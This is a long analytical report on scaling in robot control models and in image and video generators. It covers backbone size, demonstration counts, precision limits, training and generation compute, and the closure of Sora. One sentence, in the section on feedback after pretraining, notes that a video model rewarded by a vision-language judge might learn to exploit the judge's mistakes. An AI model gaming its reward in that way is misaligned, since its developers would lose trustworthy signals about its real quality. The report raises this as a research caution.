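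Whether the same data helps a robot model can depend on how developers describe movements. A command can specify where the gripper should go relative to the room or relative to its own position at the start of the chunk. The second description depends less on where the robot stands, so it carries over better from one robot to another. With it, pretraining on the full mixture raised success on RoboCasa from 45.1% to 50.0%. With step-by-step movements described relative to the room, the same data made almost no difference (41.8% before and 41.7% after), so a developer who had tried only that version might have concluded that scaling robot data doesn't work.

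LingBot-VLA's steady gains are compatible with these results, because its nine robot types and the robots in its tests all have two arms. Wu and colleagues' comparison also shows the value of pretraining data that closely matches the test robot. GR00T N1.6 did slightly better than π0.5 on the Galaxea R1Pro robot (14.3% against 14.1%) but much worse on the AgileX robot (3.3% against 17.2%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of Galaxea R1Pro data in GR00T's pretraining. An extra hour of recordings therefore helps much more on some robots than on others, and a scaling law based on total hours does not account for this difference.

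### Larger backbones

Most VLA models have backbones of a few billion parameters, which is small for a text model. Yu and colleagues attached the same design of action head to six backbones ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They froze the backbones and trained only the action heads, using the same demonstrations for each. They tested the policies on LIBERO, RoboCasa and LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings in ways the policies did not see in training.

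| Backbone | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

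The largest backbone did best on every test, leading by nearly 14 points on LIBERO-PRO. Each LIBERO-PRO score combines 1,500 attempts, so luck during testing can't explain that gap. But scores didn't rise consistently with size. Between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, success on LIBERO-PRO fell in the Qwen family and rose in the Cosmos family, though the 8-billion-parameter model did best in that family. RoboCasa scores hardly changed. For each size, the paper's summary chart plots the best score among small backbones of that size or smaller, which hides any drop.

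Almost all of the improvement on LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa therefore comes with the switch to DeepSeek, which differs from the other backbones in training data as well as size. It also turned each observation into 568 tokens, while the others used 212. More tokens may preserve finer visual detail, which would help a robot whatever the backbone's size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to test different sizes of backbone from one family, trained on the same data and using the same number of tokens per observation.

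DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a fraction of its 552 billion parameters for each token. Yu and colleagues also read the vectors after 20 of its 40 layers and did not run the rest. They did something similar with the small backbones, but those use every parameter in the layers they run. The difference in computation per token is therefore much smaller than the 276-fold difference in total parameters.

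Freezing the backbones may also put the small ones at a disadvantage, because those are practical to train on robot data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training the whole model instead of freezing its backbone raised the best LIBERO score from 77.3% to 86.4%. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone on their video and trained all of its parameters. It scored 98.3% on LIBERO, compared with 96.1% for ScaleVLA. The training recipes differ too much for a fair comparison between sizes, but a small backbone is clearly good enough for familiar tasks.

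A large backbone seems most valuable when demonstrations are scarce. Yu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on the part of LIBERO that tests whether a robot can pursue the goal named in an instruction. The three smaller backbones are all Cosmos models:

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
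| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

With 10 demonstrations, the largest backbone did better than the smallest did with 50. The Cosmos models also improve fairly regularly with size here, which is better evidence for scaling than the LIBERO-PRO results. But every policy trained for only 5,000 steps, and the smallest one had not finished learning. When Yu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with five demonstrations per task, the gap between the largest and smallest backbones shrank from 38 points to 10, and on a set of longer tasks it shrank from 38 points to 21. A good part of the larger backbones' advantage was therefore that they learned faster. That saves training time, but it means a larger backbone replaces fewer demonstrations than the table suggests.

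Zhao and colleagues made a smaller comparison between two of their own models from the same family. They tested both on six real tasks, such as flipping a steak and clearing a table, with 35 attempts at each. The model with a 4-billion-parameter backbone did better on all six tasks and succeeded in 60% of attempts overall, compared with 51% for the model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The gap was larger on VLABench, a simulated test of whether robots understand instructions, where the larger model averaged 51.9% and the smaller one 37.2%. On familiar tabletop tasks, the larger model led by only half a point. These results fit the idea that a larger backbone helps more with understanding an instruction than with carrying out a movement.

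### Plugging in a charger

A larger backbone also seems to improve fine movements, based on the real-robot test in *ScaleVLA*. One arm has to pick up a phone charger and hand it to the other, which inserts it into a power strip. Yu and colleagues compared the 552-billion-parameter backbone with the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model and with the backbone of π0.5, a small model that had already been trained on a lot of robot data.

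| Backbone | Usual positions | Altered positions | Typical time to insert the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

With only ten attempts each, two equally good policies that together succeeded 13 times would still split those successes at least as unevenly as 4 and 9 about 6% of the time. The operator also judged the results, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the models' identities. A real difference is more likely because all the failures in the usual positions happened during insertion and the largest backbone also inserted the plug faster, but we can't say how large the difference is.

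π0.5 succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 for the largest backbone and 9 for the small Cosmos model. Pretraining a small backbone on robot data therefore achieved nearly as much as using a backbone with hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody has yet combined robot pretraining with such a large backbone in a test like this, so we don't know whether their benefits would add up.

### Can a general model control a robot directly?

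In September and October 2026, researchers tested whether GPT-6 Astra could control robots without an action head trained on demonstrations. The robotics company Galbot published *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, and NVIDIA published *Astranomy*. Summarizing this work, Yu and colleagues report that Astra could generate robot actions, handle objects and improve through physical feedback while its parameters stayed fixed. It could also work with policies trained on demonstrations. These abilities seem to come mostly from its general training in areas such as vision, spatial reasoning and programming.

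If that is right, robots can benefit from the scaling of general models even when robot recordings are scarce. But success with one model doesn't show how much the next increase in scale will help. A third study, *Where Is Physical RSI Capability From?*, looks for a scaling law across language models that control robots in this way. Comparing finished models has the same weakness here as it does for chatbots, because the models differ in data and post-training as well as size. Several of the study's researchers also worked on *ScaleVLA*, and Galbot took part in that project, so much of this evidence comes from one group.

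Direct control is also slow and expensive, because the model repeatedly reasons and reviews its actions. *ScaleVLA* avoids this by running the backbone once per action chunk without generating any text. A chunk then takes about 216 milliseconds on four Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 115 milliseconds on one chip for the smallest Cosmos model. The gap is this small partly because the action head takes around 70 milliseconds in both cases. In the charger test, the delay per chunk was 384 milliseconds with the largest backbone and 311 with the smallest, but the largest still finished the task sooner because it inserted the plug faster. The main practical drawback of a huge backbone is therefore the extra hardware.

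### More data can't buy unlimited precision

Xu and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task becomes more exacting. They used a diffusion model with a small image network, not a VLA model, and ran all the experiments in simulation. In the main task, an arm pushes a square peg into a hole. At each width of the gap between peg and hole, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations. But the exponent shrank as the gap narrowed:

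| Gap | Exponent | Increase in demonstrations needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

They summarize the cost of precision in a formula:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, and P is the width of the gap. The constants m and n depend on the task and that success rate, and c is the system's limit. As the gap narrows towards c, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without bound. For the peg task, the estimated limit was 2.35 millimetres, so under this law no number of demonstrations would get that system to work reliably with a narrower gap.

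The limit rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the robot's wrist and fell to 1.27 millimetres with cleaner demonstrations. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that made two small corrections before inserting the peg and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. For the cleaner demonstrations, Xu and colleagues used a more direct program that succeeded only about half the time, and discarded its failed attempts. The policy learned more from these because the cautious program's corrections had made it unclear which movement should follow a given image.

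Reducing the variety of the task also improved precision. When Xu and colleagues varied only the positions of the objects, not their sizes and angles, the limit fell to 1.00 millimetre. Variety helps a robot cope with new situations, as Lin and colleagues found, but it also gives the policy more to learn. For a factory robot that repeats one operation, a narrow set of very clean demonstrations may be the better choice.

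The exact limits are uncertain. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, and Xu and colleagues estimated some of the required numbers of demonstrations by extending fitted lines. For the 4-millimetre gap, the line reaches 50% success only at around 50,000 demonstrations, while the training sets they give as examples contain 200 to 2,000. The formula could fail when extended that far. The exponents already show that data helps less as the required precision rises, so this broader result doesn't depend on extending the lines.

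Model size mattered in one of their other tasks, rolling a ball to a target. As they added demonstrations, success closely followed a power law with a larger network but didn't improve predictably with a small one. A developer who tests more data on a model that is too small may therefore wrongly conclude that data has stopped helping. The charger results raise a similar possibility, that a better backbone might lower the limit on precision as a wrist camera does. Researchers could test this by repeating the peg experiment with VLA models of several sizes.

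### Do robots improve faster with scale than language models?

Sartor and Thompson claim that robot models are still improving with scale. They searched 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics, and collected every experiment that varied data, model size or compute and reported a success rate. They fitted a separate power law to each experiment with at least three data points. Performance improved with all three resources, notably faster than in language tasks. They conclude that more data and compute are likely to make today's often poor robot models significantly better.

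The comparison with language is weak because it sets robots' success rates against language models' prediction loss. If a task takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. If scaling halves its errors, so that it gets 90% of steps right, it completes the task about 12% of the time. The success rate has grown more than tenfold, but the task failure rate has fallen only from 99% to 88%, so the same improvement can look fast or slow depending on the measure. The language exponents that Sartor and Thompson list also come from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted curves without a floor, which makes language models seem to improve more slowly than they do.

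Another problem with pooling the experiments is that the average exponent depends on which tasks researchers chose. With a little more data, an easy task can go from frequent failure to near-perfect success, while a hard one barely changes. Researchers are probably also more likely to publish an experiment in which scale helped. And a power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, so it can usually pass exactly through three data points even if the true relationship is quite different.

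The evidence is also unevenly spread. Sartor and Thompson found 147 usable experiments on data, from 20 papers, and 43 on model size, from 11 papers. All 24 experiments on compute came from a single paper.

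## How much of the quality gap between modalities is a gap in compute?

Differences in compute probably explain a good part of why video lags behind text, but less of why image models make mistakes and very little of why robots fail. The largest text model was trained with about 50 times as much compute as the largest video model for which there is a well-supported estimate, and about 1,000 times as much as a leading open image model. But image generators usually make fewer obvious mistakes than video generators despite being trained with less compute, so compute alone doesn't determine quality.

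### How much compute each kind of model has had

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, which compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. The others come from developers' reports or from calculations explained after the table.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | hardware and training time |
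| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | published size and data |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | hardware, time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | estimates range from 10^26 to 10^27 |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | at most 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| **Images** | | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 5 × 10^22 | developers' report |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 2025 | about 4 × 10^23 | reported chip time |
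| **Video** | | | |
| Movie Gen | October 2024 | just under 10^25 | developers' report |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 2024–2025 | perhaps over 10^25 | guess from quality and resources |
| **Robots** | | | |
| Backbone with 3 billion parameters | typical | about 5 × 10^22 | illustration |
| Its robot training | typical | 2 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 | illustration |

Outsiders who know what hardware a developer used can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

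compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The leaked figures for GPT-4 that Transformer cites imply that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. This calculation uses 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, running for 95 days at a third of that speed. Varying the time from 90 to 100 days and the share of peak speed from 30% to 40% gives a range of 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25. The match may mean little, because both calculations could depend on the same leak.

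The figure for Z-Image-Turbo comes from the same formula. Its developers reported using about 12,000 H100-days, 20 times the 600 that Ge and colleagues needed for their final model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation this comes to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, the 6,144 H100s that Meta used for Movie Gen would take about seven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate for Movie Gen is plausible too.

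Other estimates are much weaker. When a developer reveals too little about a text model, Epoch AI infers its compute from its benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute was public, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and for DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 times the true figure. Video models share no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI instead placed Sora and Veo above 10^25 FLOP because their videos looked better than Movie Gen's and their developers had plenty of chips. Those guesses may be right, but using them to show that more compute makes better videos would be circular.

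The gap also depends on which text model we choose. Grok 4 came out nine months after Movie Gen, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so adjusting for the date reduces the gap from 50-fold to about 15-fold. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese news site IT之家. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only most of them. But some very good text models of 2026 had at most about ten times the compute of a video model from 2024.

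### Whose compute counts?

Most of the compute used to train a robot model goes into its backbone. The blogger ameliakmichael notes that Physical Intelligence's π0 model has a backbone of 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix has one of 7 billion. By the 6ND rule, training a 3-billion-parameter backbone on 3 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the whole model on a further 51 million robot examples, as many as Wang and colleagues used in their main stage, would take 2 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP at 212 to 1,000 tokens per example, which is less than 2% of the total.

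A company could therefore greatly increase a robot model's total compute by choosing a larger backbone, without training the model any more on moving things. Robots have had less compute for learning to act, but not necessarily for learning to see and understand instructions.

Image generation inside a general assistant raises a similar problem. Epoch AI found no image model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it estimated that GPT-4o, which can make images, was trained with about 4 × 10^25. Most of that compute probably went into text. It is partly a matter of definition whether GPT-4o was the largest image model of its time or a text model with a modest amount of image training.

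### What a five-second clip costs

The technical report *Wan* (2025) describes an open-weight video model from Alibaba in enough detail to estimate the compute needed to generate a clip. The larger version of Wan 2.1 has 14 billion parameters. Wan-AI's *Wan2.1* (2025) lists 40 layers, a width of 5,120 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) and an inner layer width of 13,824. Each layer has eight attention matrices of 5,120 × 5,120 values and two inner-layer matrices of 5,120 × 13,824, or about 351 million parameters. The 40 layers therefore have 14.05 billion, which matches the stated size.

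Wan compresses 81 frames to 21, as the model in the cube study did, and leaves one token for each 16×16 block of pixels. A clip of 81 frames at 1280×720 pixels, which lasts five seconds at 16 frames per second, therefore has

21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens

Each pass through the model has two main costs. Every parameter does about two operations per token:

2 × 14 × 10^9 × 75,600 ≈ 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP

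That is slightly too high, because some parameters process the prompt instead of the video. The model also compares every token with every other, which is called attention and costs four operations per layer, per unit of width, for each pair of tokens:

4 × 40 × 5,120 × 75,600² ≈ 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP

One pass therefore takes about 6.8 × 10^15 FLOP, more than two thirds of it for attention. Wan typically needs about 50 denoising steps, and guidance doubles the number of passes to about 100, which take about 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP in total.

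A text model with 70 billion parameters needs 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 500, or 7 × 10^13 FLOP, to write a 500-token answer, not counting the small amount of compute needed to read the question. The clip takes nearly 10,000 times as much, even though the video model is only a fifth of the size. The ratio falls to about 1,700 with a text model of 405 billion parameters, and to below 100 if the 70-billion-parameter model reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering.

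In theory, an H100 at 40% utilisation would need almost half an hour for the clip and less than a fifth of a second for the short answer. In practice, the difference is smaller, because a text model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the chip idle unless it serves many users at once. Developers can also speed up video generation. *Wan* reports that reusing results from earlier denoising steps made generation 1.62 times as fast, and that lower-precision attention gave a further speedup of at least 1.27 times. If the two speedups multiply, they halve the generation time.

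### Why longer clips cost so much more

Doubling the number of tokens doubles the computation done with the parameters but quadruples the number of token pairs to compare. The next table applies the same formulas to other outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Output | Tokens | Parameter cost per pass (10^15 FLOP) | Attention cost per pass (10^15 FLOP) | 100 passes (10^17 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
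| One 720p picture | 3,600 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5 seconds, 480p | 32,760 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 seconds, 720p | 75,600 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 seconds, 720p | 147,600 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 22 |
| 20 seconds, 720p | 291,600 | 8.2 | 69.7 | 78 |

Lengthening a video from five seconds to ten multiplies the compute required by 3.2, and going from ten to twenty multiplies it by 3.5. At a million tokens, or a little over a minute of 720p video, attention can take up to 95% of the training time, according to *Wan*. Limiting attention to recent frames can avoid this growth, but the model may then lose information about what an object looked like before it went out of view.

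### How the cost holds models back

The same arithmetic applies during training, where each clip takes about three times as much compute as a single forward pass. With 10^25 FLOP, a model like Wan could train on about 490 million five-second clips at 720p, or 680,000 hours of video. The 6ND rule would give a figure more than three times as high because it leaves out attention.

Wan's developers saved compute by starting with small pictures, then training on five-second clips at 192, 480 and finally 720 pixels. By the formulas above, a clip of 192×192 pixels takes about 1/74 as much compute as a 720p one. All the clips were five seconds long, so the model never trained on a longer event. That may be one reason video models have trouble showing the late consequences of an early event. Training on a 20-second clip at 720p would take 11 times as much compute as training on a five-second one.

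Open video models are also small. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) tests versions of Wan with 5 billion and 14 billion parameters and LongCat-Video with 13.6 billion, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Memory is a stronger reason to keep video models small than the compute needed for attention. A version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters can make a five-second clip at 480p in about four minutes on an ordinary gaming card, which the 14-billion-parameter version couldn't do. The compute for attention grows more slowly than the number of parameters when developers make a model wider. Doubling Wan's width would give it about four times the parameters, but a 720p clip would take only about 2.6 times as much compute.

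Compute falls in direct proportion to the number of denoising steps. A model that worked in four steps without separate guidance passes would need 4 passes instead of 100, but it would have fewer chances to correct its early guesses.

The size of a robot's model is limited by how quickly it must respond, as well as by the compute budget. As ameliakmichael points out, a humanoid has to adjust its joints hundreds to thousands of times a second to stay upright. Suppose each adjustment requires a model to process 212 tokens, as the small backbones in *ScaleVLA* do. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10^11 operations in a millisecond, enough for a model with about 0.9 billion parameters. Ten decisions a second would allow a model 100 times larger, but it wouldn't fit in the chip's memory. The computer inside a robot is also usually slower than an H100. Developers therefore leave balance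 to small, fast controllers and run the large model less often, as *ScaleVLA* does by planning several movements at once.

### Did compute decide which products survived in 2026?

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app, and says the app became unavailable on 26 April. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) relays a report that the company had to "make trade-offs on products that have high compute costs". Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that OpenAI wanted the chips for its coding and business products. The newsletter Sources gives a similar account, and OpenAI's statement, quoted in Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, mentions growing demand for compute.

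Compute was therefore a stated reason for closing Sora, but probably not the only one. People had lost interest in the app within months, it had caused trouble over copyright and deepfakes, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. Google and xAI carried on with video, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that OpenAI may return to it. The closure shows that OpenAI could earn more from its chips elsewhere, but it doesn't show that video models had stopped improving.

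Text products ran short of compute too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan in September because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems. The company had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023. When there isn't enough compute for every paying text customer, a video clip that uses as much as thousands of short answers has to be very valuable to justify making it.

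The shortage affects quality indirectly. Companies have less reason to pay for a larger training run when a product earns little per chip, so high running costs can keep a modality behind even if its scaling law is as good as text's.

### The equal-compute hypothesis

The simplest explanation for the quality gap is that image, video and robot models are where text models were a few years ago, and would catch up if they had the same compute. The fitted curves give this some support. Grok 4's compute was about 1,200 times Z-Image-Turbo's. At the exponent of 0.16 that Ge and colleagues found, an increase of that size would remove about two thirds of an image model's reducible loss. For video, at an exponent of 0.15, 50 times Movie Gen's compute would remove about 44% of the reducible loss. These forecasts go far beyond the data, but they suggest that a large improvement is possible. Ability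 can also rise abruptly with compute, as it did in the Rubik's Cube experiments.

The hypothesis doesn't explain differences between modalities as well. Image generators have had less compute than video generators, but their output doesn't look worse. Generating a picture is easier, since nothing has to move or stay consistent from one frame to the next. Because tasks differ in difficulty, we can't infer from a lower quality score that a modality has had too little compute.

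Leading image models also don't seem to need enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI noted in mid-2025 that Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards even though its developer probably couldn't afford 10^25 FLOP. Ge and colleagues trained their final model with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a text model with 1 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens. That text model would be far behind the frontier, but the image model was competitive with Z-Image-Turbo in its developers' own tests. Either current tests don't measure much of what more compute would improve, or compute affects the rankings of image models less than those of text models.

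OpenAI has called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video". That may be a fair description of its ability, but if Epoch AI's guess is right, Sora used at least 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which Transformer's comparison puts at about 10^21 FLOP. GPT-2 was itself larger than GPT-1. Video may need that much more compute for the same progress, or something else may be holding it back.

### Is data the real limit?

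Robot models are probably limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of compute. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of recordings are the largest collection mentioned so far. If a model takes in two observations a second at 212 tokens each, they amount to about 410 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 21 billion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The useful amount of data is probably lower, because the rule comes from text and two views of a table half a second apart are nearly identical.

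ameliakmichael argues that the backbone is not usually the bottleneck, because a robot gains little from a better one once it can identify the objects on a table. The *ScaleVLA* experiments partly contradict this, though robot pretraining helped nearly as much there as a huge backbone. ameliakmichael also suggests how a future general model might get around the shortage, by building more realistic simulations or working out the missing movements from ordinary video. In that case, compute spent on text would improve robots after all, by producing the data they lack.

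Pictures and video are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could triple the data available for training large models by 2030. Good captions are harder to find, and the experiment by Esser and colleagues showed how much they can help a model place objects correctly.

Wan's developers built their own captioning model and collected special examples to train it. To teach it to count, they searched for pictures whose descriptions contained number words, used a language model to extract the object and its number, and kept a picture only if a separate detector counted the same number of objects. They also labelled some clips by hand because leading commercial models described camera angles and movement poorly. If lack of compute were the only problem, this work would have brought little benefit. Captions seem to explain a meaningful part of the errors in following prompts,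 but much less of the errors in how things move.

### Learning details that don't matter

The training objective may waste much of the compute used on image and video models. The squared-error loss in *Wan* gives a patch of grass the same weight as a patch of the same size that shows a hand. Text models also learn from many trivial tokens, but a text token rarely describes something as unimportant as the exact shade of a wall.

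The best evidence again comes from the cube, where training a small video model to also predict the sticker colours helped about as much as using 30 times the compute. That is more than half of the 50-fold difference in compute between Movie Gen and Grok 4. Nobody has an equally good signal for ordinary video. If one existed, a better objective could help nearly as much as closing the compute gap, though the benefit might be much smaller in scenes where it isn't clear what matters.

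This explanation is partly compatible with a gap in compute. A model that learns textures first and events later will eventually learn both if it has enough compute, so a bad objective means that video needs more compute, not necessarily that it is impossible. If the explanation is right, video models given the same compute as text models would still be worse at showing what happens next.

### Do people judge pictures more harshly?

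Errors are often easier to notice in video than in text. Suppose a video clip and a text answer each contain 50 details, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Both have a 39% chance of containing at least one error. A viewer may spot an error such as a sixth finger within seconds, but a wrong date may go unnoticed unless the reader checks every claim.

This probably makes text look better than it is, but it can't explain failures that are measured automatically, such as the misplaced objects that a detector found in Esser and colleagues' pictures. It can't explain robots' failures either, because a robot that misses the socket with a plug has failed no matter how critical the viewer is.

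People can also be too lenient. A casual viewer, for example, would have accepted the convincing but wrongly coloured cubes. Viewers seem strict about faces and hands but forgiving about cause and effect, so human ratings could make video look worse or better than it is. Researchers could measure this by planting errors of similar importance in clips and written answers, and recording how often people notice them when they aren't told to look.

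### Feedback after pretraining

Text models have gained much from training on answers that a program can check. According to IT之家, Kaplan showed that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical pretraining losses (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876, slightly above the range inferred for it earlier, but scored only 137. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

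A video model with the same pretraining compute as o3 would therefore still lack what made o3 much better than GPT-4o. No program can reliably decide whether a clip of someone pouring tea is correct. Wan's developers used a vision-language model to look for physical errors, such as objects passing through each other, but only as part of a benchmark. Their post-training was further training on selected high-quality clips. A vision-language model could provide feedback for reinforcement learning, but the video model might learn to exploit the vision-language model's mistakes, as image models can do by making colours more vivid.

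Even with a perfect judge, this feedback would take a lot of compute. Sixteen attempts at a five-second 720p clip take about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP with Wan, while sixteen chains of reasoning of 5,000 tokens each take about 1.1 × 10^16 with a 70-billion-parameter text model. Practising on a million video prompts this way would use more compute than all of Movie Gen's training. Weaker feedback and scarce compute make each other worse, though a developer could reduce the compute needed by practising on shorter, smaller clips with fewer steps.

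It is often easy to check whether a robot has succeeded at a task, but every attempt happens in real time and someone has to put the objects back afterward. Simulated attempts take much less time and work, but simulators model friction and delicate contact poorly.

### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison at equal compute would have to count the compute used to train every component a model inherits. For Wan, that means the text encoder, the compressor and the captioning model, which is itself built on a Qwen language model. The main network accounts for more than 85% of the compute in Wan's own training, but that figure excludes the earlier training of these components. Researchers would also have to find the best model size and amount of data for each modality, because the choices that suit text would put images at a disadvantage. They would need to repeat the comparison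 at several compute budgets, since results at a single budget can't show whether the gap is closing.

Finding a common measure of quality is harder. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues came close to matching training across modalities by using nearly the same transformer for text, images and video at overlapping compute budgets. But they compared losses, and a one-nat difference in loss doesn't represent the same difference in quality for text as for pixels. Tong and colleagues trained a single model on several modalities with carefully matched budgets, but they too mainly measured how each loss scaled.

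One solution is to give models the same task in different forms. Guo and colleagues did something like this with the cube, and a tiny network that predicted the colours directly did far better than video models hundreds of times larger. This suggests that the form of the output can matter far more than the compute budget, although the comparison wasn't at equal compute. Researchers could extend it by training text, image and video models on the same simulated events with equal compute, then having each predict what happens next in its own modality and checking the predictions against the simulator.
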